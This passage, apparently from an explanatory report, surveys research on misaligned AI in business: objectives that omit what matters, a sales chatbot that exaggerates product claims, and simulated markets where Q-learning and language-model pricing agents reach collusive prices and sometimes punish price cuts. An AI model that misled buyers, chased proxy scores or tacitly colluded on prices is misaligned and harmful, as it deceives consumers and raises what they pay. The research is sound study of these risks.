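That may be harmless if the floor is comfortable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the outcome is arbitrarily bad. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the feasible states worth at least any given amount must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Second, the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough. The machine then eventually pushes overall value below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes and however the machine optimises.

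Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. Software that maximises revenue plus engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, which is worse than at the start, though a firm that tested the software only briefly would have seen an improvement.

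A firm's informed customers can walk away from a bad deal, but misled customers may accept one and end up worse off than if they had bought nothing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything its objective omits, which is hard when nobody has a full list of the omissions. The other is to keep updating the objective so it always covers whatever currently matters most. This second remedy works only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review its objective. Pricing software is unlikely to meet that condition if it changes prices every few minutes and managers review its objective once a quarter.

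An objective that includes the real goal can still fail if it also rewards a step towards that goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a small reward for an intermediate step is enough to keep a system at that step, because after reaching the goal it would have to wait a long time for any further reward. An advertising system rewarded for both purchases and clicks could similarly end up collecting clicks instead of driving purchases.

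Market forces may limit how far software drifts from its firm's goal. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and chasing a proxy score. When agents everywhere do less useful work, firms need fewer employees and wages fall, which makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents' objective gives some weight to profit, this draws them back towards useful work. The effect weakens if chasing the score makes a loss shared by all firms more likely, because such a loss reduces profits but not scores. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied that agents would divert fairly little capacity to the score. That is weak evidence about real firms, and the mechanism works only on agents whose objective already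 includes profit.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two standards for an AI system. Direct alignment means pursuing its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects others. Social alignment means pursuing society's broader goals, taking into account everyone the system affects.

Direct alignment can fail because operators misjudge what they want, because they convey it badly, or because the system carries it out badly. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed because he chose too narrow a goal. If he finds out and keeps running the system, it is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed. Better engineering would help only in the first case,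 although the software is the same in both.

Suppose 1,000 people visit an online shop. If its chatbot describes a product accurately, 50 of them buy it. Each sale is worth 20 to the firm and 10 to the buyer, so the firm makes 1,000 and consumers gain 500.

An exaggerated message sells to 60 people but misleads 20 of them. With an accurate message, ten of those 20 would have chosen a suitable version and the other ten would have bought nothing. The remaining 40 buyers gain 10 each. A misled buyer loses 15 unless they return the product, in which case they lose nothing and the return costs the firm 40 in lost margin and handling.

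| Message | Sales | Returns | Firm's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Exaggerated, many returns | 60 | 10 | 800 | 250 |
| Exaggerated, few returns | 60 | 2 | 1,120 | 130 |

A chatbot rewarded for sales will exaggerate whether ten people return the product or only two. If ten do, the exaggeration costs the firm 200 and consumers 250, so rewarding profit instead would help both. If only two do, the exaggeration earns the firm an extra 120 and leaves consumers 370 worse off, and a chatbot that perfectly follows an instruction to maximise profit will still mislead people.

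The firm breaks even at five returns, or a quarter of the misled buyers. Whether its interests match its customers' therefore depends partly on how easily buyers can spot the problem and return the product. Misleading buyers is more profitable when they bear more of the losses themselves.

Exaggeration could also lose the firm future business. In the case with two returns, 18 people keep a product that disappoints them. If the firm then loses future business worth about 7 or more from each of them, exaggeration is no longer profitable. Such losses appear slowly, which is why Google has run long-term experiments on how its advertisements affect users' later behaviour.

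The distinction between direct and social alignment is clearer for deception than for high prices. Korinek and Balwit count manipulating people into buying things on false pretexts as an externality, a harm imposed on others without their agreement, but a buyer who knowingly pays a high price has agreed to it. They also accept that lawful competition can be socially aligned even when it hurts rival firms. Because people disagree about many things, they require socially aligned systems to respect only the preferences that society broadly shares. Most people would condemn the exaggerated message, but they may disagree about whether a monopolist should charge 60 for something that costs 20 to make.

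### What should a firm maximise?

If software can follow a firm's goal faithfully, the choice of goal matters more. Economists and lawyers have argued about what that goal should be since at least the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd debated in the *Harvard Law Review* whether companies should serve only their shareholders.

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for profit in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argued that a manager is the agent of a company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. In his view, managers who hold prices down to fight inflation, for example, are spending the owners' money on a cause that nobody elected them to pursue and that they have no special knowledge of how to advance. He thought that such decisions belonged to governments, or to individuals spending their own money, and that customers could take their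 business elsewhere.

Friedman also held that managers should follow the law and ethical custom, and that firms should compete "without deception or fraud". His doctrine would therefore allow the price of 60 but rule out the exaggerated message, even when it raises profit. A human manager can be expected to know these limits without being told, but an optimiser whose objective contains only profit has no such limits, so it pursues profit further than Friedman recommended.

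In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) agree that managers should serve shareholders but dispute that shareholders want only money. Many people pay more for fair-trade coffee or an electric car, and they may want the companies they own to show similar concern. Friedman would answer that companies should make the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where a shareholder can do as much good with the money as the company can, but not where making the profit causes harm that shareholders cannot cheaply undo. In their example, it might be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than for shareholders to donate the profit to gun control.

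The exaggerated message fits Hart and Zingales's argument. When there are few returns, it earns shareholders an extra 120 but costs consumers 370, so the extra profit could not cover the damage. In their model, each shareholder gives harm to others a weight between zero and one, and would vote for the accurate message if that weight were above 120/370, or about a third. The same reasoning can apply to prices. Cutting the monopolist's price from 60 to 50 would cost its owners 100 and benefit buyers by 450, so a shareholder with a weight above 0.22 would support the cut. Shareholders who are also customers have another reason to prefer lower prices, as Hart and Zingales note of car buyers who own shares in General Motors.

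Managers could use ethical goals as cover for serving themselves. Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. As Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits* explains, shareholders who care only about profit can vote a proposal down. Shareholders could not vote on each of the thousands of messages that software tests, but they could vote on a general rule, such as never rewarding the software for sales that customers later return. It is less clear that they would, because the evidence in Hart and Zingales's *The New Corporate Governance* that shareholders will sacrifice some market value comes from campaigns on environmental and social issues, and those shareholders may care less about what customers pay.

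### Are customers principals?

One objection to treating the consumer as the first principal in the chain is that consumers do not delegate authority to firms. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a principal as someone who delegates authority to an agent to act on her behalf. A hotel guest is instead trading with the hotel, and each knows that the other would like a better price. On this view, a hotel that charges a high rate does not betray the guest, whose protection comes from competition, the law and the freedom to leave.

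The objection is persuasive for prices, because a buyer who can see the price does not need to trust the seller. It is weaker for advice, because the person asking often cannot easily check the answer. A car owner who asks a mechanic what is wrong relies on the mechanic's knowledge, much as an employer who cannot observe a worker's effort relies on the worker. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot which product suits them is in the same position, even though the chatbot works for the shop.

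## Simulated markets: pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

Competition would protect buyers less if sellers' pricing programs learned to stop undercutting each other. Firms rarely disclose how their software works, so researchers have built their own pricing programs and let them compete in simulated markets.

### Why repeated competition can keep prices high

In a small example from den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel's *Artificial Collusion* (2022), two sellers of similar products each choose between two prices. The higher, 1.93, is the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. The lower, 1.47, is the competitive benchmark, where each seller does best given its rival's current price if it ignores how the rival might react later. The table gives one seller's profit per period.

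| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

If the sellers meet only once, each earns more by charging 1.47, whatever the other charges. Both therefore charge 1.47 and earn 0.2229, although each would earn more if both charged 1.93.

Suppose the sellers compete every period, and each charges 1.93 until one of them cuts its price, then 1.47 for ever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. A seller that cuts its price gains about 0.03 once and loses about 0.11 in every later period. If it values next period's profit at 95% of today's, keeping the price at 1.93 is worth 6.75 in total and cutting it is worth 4.60. Cutting would be more profitable only if the seller valued next period's profit at less than about 21% of today's.

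High prices can therefore last without any agreement between sellers. Many writers use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive prices (prices above the competitive benchmark) that learning programs reach without being designed to. Economists often use "collusion" more narrowly, for high prices sustained by the prospect of punishment for price cuts. Much of the dispute over simulations is about whether the narrower sense applies.

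### How Q-learning works

The best-known simulations are in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The pricing programs used Q-learning, a method from 1989 that stores what a program has learned in a table. Each row stands for a situation, here the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the last period, and each column stands for a price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation and pricing as well as possible afterwards, with later profit counting for less.

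In each period, the program finds the row for the last pair of prices and usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It then observes its profit and its rival's new price, and updates the one cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much the next period counts. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the program earns 0.32, and the best estimate in the next row is 6. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6), or about 5.15.

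The program also has to try prices that look worse, because its early estimates are unreliable. Calvano and colleagues made it choose at random with probability e^(−βt) in period t, which meant it experimented less over time. In the main experiment β was four millionths, so the program still chose 14% of its prices at random after 500,000 periods and 2% after a million.

The programs had no built-in model of demand, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. But each row recorded the rival's last price, so a program could learn to respond when the rival cut its price.

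### The Calvano experiment

The simulated customers chose between two equally good products, each costing 1 to supply, or bought nothing. Seller 1's share of customers was

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

Under this formula, a seller that cuts its price wins some but not all of its rival's customers. The programs could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from about 1.43, just below the competitive benchmark, to about 1.97, just above the monopoly price.

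Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They stopped a session once both programs' preferred prices in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. This took between about 400,000 and several million periods. Nearly all sessions settled, almost always at prices between the competitive benchmark and the monopoly price.

They measured the result with a profit-gain index:

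profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit-gain index is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the monopoly price. Both programs often charged about 1.78. By the demand formula, each then earns 0.3223, so the index is (0.3223 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or about 0.87. The index averaged 0.85 in the main experiment, and its average ranged from about 0.7 to 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration.

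| Price charged by both | Profit per seller | Profit gain | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive benchmark) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 1.78 (a common learned price) | 0.322 | 0.87 | 0.443 |
| 1.93 (monopoly price) | 0.338 | 1 | 0.327 |

At 1.78, consumer surplus is 38% lower than at the competitive benchmark. The index can exaggerate how far prices have risen, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. A price of 1.78 is about two-thirds of the way from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly price, yet it brings 87% of the possible profit gain. A fairly high score also doesn't prove collusion. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best reply to a rival that picks prices at random is about 1.58. Two programs that both charged that price would score about 0.38.

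To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by cutting to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The response made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs cut further. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence of punishment, because prices that were simply drifting back to their earlier level should not first move further from it.

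Two other tests supported this reading. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive benchmark. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also priced close to it, with a profit gain of 0.16 when the discount factor δ was 0.35.

Prices also stayed high under many changes to the market. The profit gain was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and between 0.7 and 0.8 when demand varied at random. The most disruptive change was having a seller enter and leave the market at random, which reduced the gain to below 0.6 and made price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

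### Learning time and identical rivals

At one price change an hour, a typical session of 850,000 periods would last 97 years. Den Boer and colleagues argue that the method is inherently slow. While a rival is choosing prices mostly at random, it won't respond to a price cut, so keeping prices high gains nothing. In their two-price market, a pair of grim triggers becomes stable only after the share of random choices falls below about 52%. A more forgiving strategy, which returns to the high price after both sellers have charged the low one, becomes stable only below about 29%. Even then, both programs have to try the high price at the same moment, often more than once, before they learn that it is profitable. In these simulations, 41% of runs ended with both programs using the forgiving strategy and 2% with two grim triggers. In 53%, at least one program could have earned more by changing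 its strategy.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train programs in a simulation before using them. They tested the value of such training by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

They also predicted that better algorithms would learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested this in the same market with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks instead of a table, so each experience also changes the estimates for similar prices. These programs could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years if prices change hourly. Punishment made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of the cases tested, and in the others the gain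 from cutting was typically a few hundredths of a percent. A firm could plausibly use a pricing system for six years, but demand and rivals would rarely stay the same for that long.

The simulated sellers are also unrealistically alike. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* points out that they use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same time, although the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried earned more. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely. *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021) describes an experiment in which a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learner instead of colluding with it. Calvano and colleagues accept that markets where sellers use different algorithms need more study.

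The outcome also depends on how many prices the algorithms can choose from. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied Q-learners that took turns setting prices. They settled on collusive strategies when they had few prices to choose from. As the number of prices grew, they increasingly ended in cycles, though prices stayed above the competitive level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, increased the number of prices in the Calvano market from 15 to 200 without allowing more training. The average price fell from 64% to 23% of the way between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

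### Punishment or failure to learn

High prices might also result from poor learning. Suppose a program once tried a low price while its rival happened to charge an even lower one. It earned little, recorded a low profit estimate for that price, and rarely tried it again. Both programs could then keep charging high prices because neither has learned that undercutting is profitable.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared programs that learn only from the price they charged with programs that also work out what every other price would have earned. When neither kind gave any weight to future profit, the first kind charged considerably more than the second, which priced competitively. Abada and Lambin, as summarised by den Boer and colleagues, similarly suggest that too little exploration causes some "seemingly collusive" outcomes.

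In a reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano and colleagues attribute the difference to how the programs explore, and maintain that programs that explore at random do learn genuine collusion. In their earlier work, short-sighted programs priced close to the competitive benchmark, which supports this claim because those programs also learned only from the prices they charged.

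Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined the punishment by training 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the Calvano market and then switching learning off. They confirmed the original result. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, prices nearly always recovered, and the forced cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Punishing a price rise would serve little purpose in a strategy meant to protect high prices. In nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point, so a recovery after a cut doesn't show that the programs were responding to the cut itself.

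They also calculated the best strategy each program could have followed against its partner, which would have earned 17.5% more on average than the program did. Calvano and colleagues had found an average gain of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the gap to a difference in method. As they read it, the earlier calculation covers a single price change followed by a return to the old strategy, while theirs covers a planned series of changes. When they trained five pairs for as long as Calvano and colleagues had, the average gain from the best strategy was still 10.4%.

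In another test, each program faced a rival playing a grim trigger strategy, which charges a high price until the first cut and the competitive price from then on. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut the rival and permanently lost its cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote working punishment strategies by hand into tables of the same size, so the table format was not the cause. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also derives conditions under which Q-learners' strategies coincide with a grim trigger. Q-learners can therefore learn real punishment in principle, but most of the trained pairs in this market had not.

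Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but how long that price lasts depends on which one is right. If punishment keeps the price high, even a well-informed seller loses by cutting its price. If the programs have just stopped trying other prices, a seller with better software could profit by undercutting, and a new competitor could disrupt the pattern, at least until the programs adapted to each other again.

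### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay near the monopoly level even without punishment or a failure to learn. This can happen when one seller uses a respected learning method and the other simply maximises its own revenue. The first seller's method is "no-regret", meaning that in the long run it earns at least as much as any single fixed price would have earned.

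Suppose a learning algorithm and a rival seller offer the same product, which costs nothing to supply. Customers buy from the cheaper seller and will pay up to £10. The rival charges £10 on 40% of days, chosen at random, and £3.90 on the rest. The algorithm can charge £3.89 and sell every day, or charge £9.99 and sell on 40% of days, earning about £4.00 a day on average. It therefore learns to charge £9.99. Customers pay £6.34 on average, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

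The second seller ignores the learner's prices, so it cannot be threatening to punish anything. If it charged £9.98 every day, the learner would adapt and undercut it, so it varies its price. With a more finely graded mix of prices, customers would pay about 74% of the monopoly price, matching the figure Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically. A ban on programs that retaliate would not prevent this outcome.

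The result depends on the two sellers using different approaches. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that prices in this simple market converge to the competitive level when both sellers use common no-regret methods. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, likewise found that most standard learning programs end up near the competitive price.

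### Programs that ignore their rivals

Some pricing software estimates demand using only the seller's own prices and sales. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyses what happens when competing sellers use it. In one example, a seller's average sales are 2.5 − p + 0.4r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. With zero costs, the competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08.

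If the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together, each seller loses few customers when it raises its price, because its rival has become more expensive too. A program that ignores the rival's price therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. If the two prices are always equal, sales appear to follow 2.5 − 0.6p, and the price that maximises revenue on that estimate is 2.08, the monopoly price. If the price changes are unrelated, each program estimates its customers' sensitivity correctly, and prices settle at 1.56.

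Wu and Zeevi proved that when such programs gradually stop experimenting, their average prices can settle at many different levels. In simulations, most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers experimented equally, but prices clustered around it when one experimented much more than the other. If both keep experimenting, prices converge to the competitive outcome, though this costs the sellers some revenue.

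A seller that includes its rival's prices in its estimates earns more in the long run than one that ignores them, whichever approach the rival takes. Two sellers choosing between these kinds of software would therefore both choose the kind that includes rivals' prices, and prices would become competitive. This gives reason to expect high prices from such software to be fragile, but it assumes that sellers can observe each other's prices and that their programs maximise only the current period's revenue.

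### From possibility to frequency

These studies show that independent programs can reach high prices without instructions or communication, and in more than one way. They do not measure how often this happens in real markets. Frick reports that punishment worked in 36% of cases, but those cases were simulated tests under settings that a researcher chose. Estimating how often it works in real markets would require knowing which algorithms competing firms use, how much those algorithms experiment, and how long they run undisturbed. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widely used in real pricing.

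Simulated markets also leave out complications that could make collusion harder. For example, Calvano and colleagues had not yet studied lasting changes in one firm's costs. When a rival cuts its price, a program without data on the rival's costs cannot easily distinguish a fall in those costs from an attempt to win customers. Managers may also override the software or limit how far it can move prices, as they did at the gift-shop chain.

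Human sellers can also keep prices above the competitive benchmark. Calvano and colleagues cite a review of early laboratory experiments in which human sellers often colluded without communicating when there were two of them, rarely when there were three, and almost never when there were four or more, although some later experiments found more collusion in larger groups. Replacing managers with software might therefore change little in a market with two sellers and more in a market with four.

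Most of these simulations also leave out the main ways pricing software could help buyers. They hold demand and costs fixed, so a program cannot discount hotel rooms that would otherwise stay empty or pass on falling costs. The simulations can measure how far learned prices exceed the competitive benchmark, but not the net effect on buyers, which also depends on those price cuts.

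## Simulated markets: language models that set prices

Q-learning programs learn slowly, which is one reason to doubt that they would collude in practice. Language models largely avoid this problem because they have already learned a great deal about prices and competition from their training text. A firm can use one as soon as someone has written its instructions.

### Two agents and two prompts

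In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) placed language models in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. Each unit costs the seller 1, the competitive benchmark price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. To choose a model, they first tested five, each as the only seller. Only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price, so they used it for both firms.

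In each of 300 periods, each agent received its cost, both sellers' prices over the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It explained its reasoning, wrote plans and insights for itself to use in the next period, and set a price. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was also software, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices.

The experiment compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the agent's top priority and told it to explore many pricing strategies. The first also told it not to do anything that undermines profitability. The second invited risky or aggressive experiments and reminded the agent that undercutting its competitor usually increases sales volume.

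Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the last 50 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive benchmark and the monopoly price. With the first, prices were substantially higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and the firms' combined profit was close to the monopoly level. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since in a separate test agents with either prompt answered in all 20 trials that a lower price would usually sell more. The wording changed how the agents used that knowledge. A regulator who read the two prompts would have little reason to suspect either.

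If prices changed hourly, 300 periods would take less than two weeks, compared with 97 years for a typical Q-learning session.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues tested the first prompt again with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, about 70% and 55% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, so the newer model took less from buyers than GPT-4 had, but it still priced well above the competitive level.

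In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and again found higher prices with the first, though prices were lower overall. With the first prompt, prices ended above the competitive benchmark in 76% of runs and above the monopoly price in about 5%. With the second, the average price was slightly below the competitive benchmark.

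### Notes about price wars

The agents' written plans offer a clue to why they kept prices high. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be what produces its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it choose again.

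Over 3,024 such restarts, the price-war sentences raised prices by 0.039 on average, a little under 5% of the monopoly markup. Implanting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Erasing the notes cannot explain both results, because prices moved in opposite directions. The price-war sentences raised prices more for agents with the second prompt (0.058) than for those with the first (0.020), perhaps because the first prompt already made agents avoid price cuts. Even the larger effect is much smaller than the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive benchmark, so a single reminder about price wars accounts for only part of that gap.

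Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of reward and punishment in the agents' prices. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent with the first prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next period, and an agent with the second charged about 0.002 less. Such small reactions would do little to make undercutting unprofitable, unlike the sharp cuts made by Calvano's Q-learners. But these figures are averages over ordinary price movements, so they cannot show how an agent would respond to a large, deliberate cut.

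### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues found that the information a firm gives a language model, and how often the firm consults it, can matter as much as which model the firm uses. They mainly used Gemini 3 Flash, in a harsher market where two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Each unit costs 0.10, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and ordinary competition would leave the price between 0.10 and about 0.13.

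In one set-up, which followed Fish's design, the agent received a period-by-period list of both sellers' prices and chose one price each period. In the other, it received only a summary of how well each of its own prices had done. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices, and the software drew each price using those probabilities until the next update. Buyers kept 15% of the available surplus when two agents of the first kind competed, and 95% when two of the second kind did.

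Bichler and colleagues returned to the Calvano market and changed one feature at a time to find out which difference mattered. Asking the agent for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the increase over the competitive benchmark. With all the changes combined, prices were only 13% of the way from that benchmark to the monopoly price. The information the agent received therefore mattered far more than the form of its answer. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

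The agents' notes changed in the same way. At least 96% of them discussed the rival when the agents saw full histories and the rival's prices, compared with at most 6% when the agents saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden.

Hiding rivals' prices would not always protect buyers. In one run, an agent with the full history competed against an agent that was given only its own results. The first kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its sales that it could charge slightly less and still sell. The market price averaged 0.26, about twice the competitive level.

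### Against ordinary learning programs

For comparison, Bichler and colleagues let seven standard learning programs compete in all 28 possible pairings, including against copies of themselves, for ten million periods. One program, UCB, favours prices it has tried least. Twenty of the 21 markets without UCB ended in the competitive range, as did five of the seven with it.

Two programs that could work out what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 periods, whereas programs that learned only from their own results took 600,000 periods in the median market. A language model can profit by undercutting these slower programs while they are still learning. Over 2,000 periods against four such slow learners, the agent with summarised data earned 71–72% of the industry's profit, mostly by charging less than its rival, and buyers kept 72–84% of the surplus. A firm can therefore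 have good reason to adopt a language model that competes hard.

A language model that holds its price high is easier to exploit. Against a language model with full price histories, a fast learning program priced one or two steps lower and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 periods the language model stopped holding its price high, and both sellers' prices fell.

### Sellers with different goals and data

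Rival firms rarely have the same goals, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested such differences in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the Calvano market, an open DeepSeek reasoning model and ten runs per condition. Two patient agents, told to value next period's profit at 95% of today's, settled at a price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive benchmark. When one was told to value only current profit, the average price was 10% above the benchmark. When both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices, the average was 7% above.

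Theory suggests why data access matters. A seller has less to lose from cutting its price if its rival may not notice. In the model that Keppo and colleagues use, keeping the high price is worthwhile only if

δ ≥ g / (g + ρl),

where δ is the weight on next period's profit, g is the one-off gain from a cut, l is the loss in each later period if the rival retaliates, and ρ is the chance that the rival detects the cut. In den Boer's two-price market, where the threshold is about 21% if the rival always notices, it rises to 73% if the rival notices only one cut in ten.

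In a typical run, the agent without data held its price at 1.60. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and ended up at 1.55, taking some of the first agent's customers.

A difference in model size did not have this effect. When a model with 32 billion parameters faced one with 14 billion, prices still ended 21% above the benchmark, although they took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held a steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually moved towards that price.

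Keppo and colleagues also repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini, running each condition five times. Two patient agents charged 2.31. The price fell to 2.00 when the agents differed in patience and to 2.09 when they differed in data access, both still above the monopoly price. Whether such differences protect buyers therefore depends heavily on the model.

### More sellers

With three patient DeepSeek agents, the average price rose to 36% above the two-seller benchmark of 1.47, compared with 11% above it with four agents and 3% with five. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion does not emerge with five sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers join the market, so comparing every price with 1.47 makes the larger markets look more competitive than they were. The last column of the table instead compares each price with the benchmark for that number of sellers, calculated from the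 same demand formula.

| Sellers | Competitive benchmark | Monopoly price | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

When three agents competed, they charged exactly the monopoly price. With five, prices never settled. The figure of 1.51 is an average of only the lowest price in the final period of each run, so most of the five sellers probably charged more. Adding sellers beyond the third lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

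In early experiments with three human sellers, the sellers rarely colluded. Replacing managers with language models could therefore make a large difference in markets of that size, if the DeepSeek result carried over to them.

The effect of a new seller also depends on how it sets prices. Garra added a third seller that ignored the other two and picked random prices centred on 1.47. The two language-model agents then charged about 1.33 with the first prompt, below the competitive benchmark of 1.38 for that market.

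### Markets with different models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied four-seller markets using cheap models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model, all with reasoning off or at its minimum. The prompt was a shortened version of Fish's first prompt, and each of 11 combinations had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table shows eight of the combinations. The consumer surplus index is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the competitive benchmark, the reverse of the profit gain.

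| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Consumer surplus index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

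The GPT agents earned profits below the competitive level because they charged too much and lost customers, so low profit does not prove that buyers did well.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The particular mix seemed to matter more. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods, and then these two models rarely changed them, so markets that included Gemini tended to settle at higher prices. Buyers did best in markets with one agent from each model. On Lee's main test, none of the seven mixing effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for any single mix is weak.

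Punishment does not seem to explain these high prices. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. In the market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged about 0.06 less and earned more. Lee calculates that a seller who charged 1.50 while three rivals held the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Such prices are probably as open to undercutting as those of Q-learners that have stopped experimenting.

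### Telling agents not to coordinate

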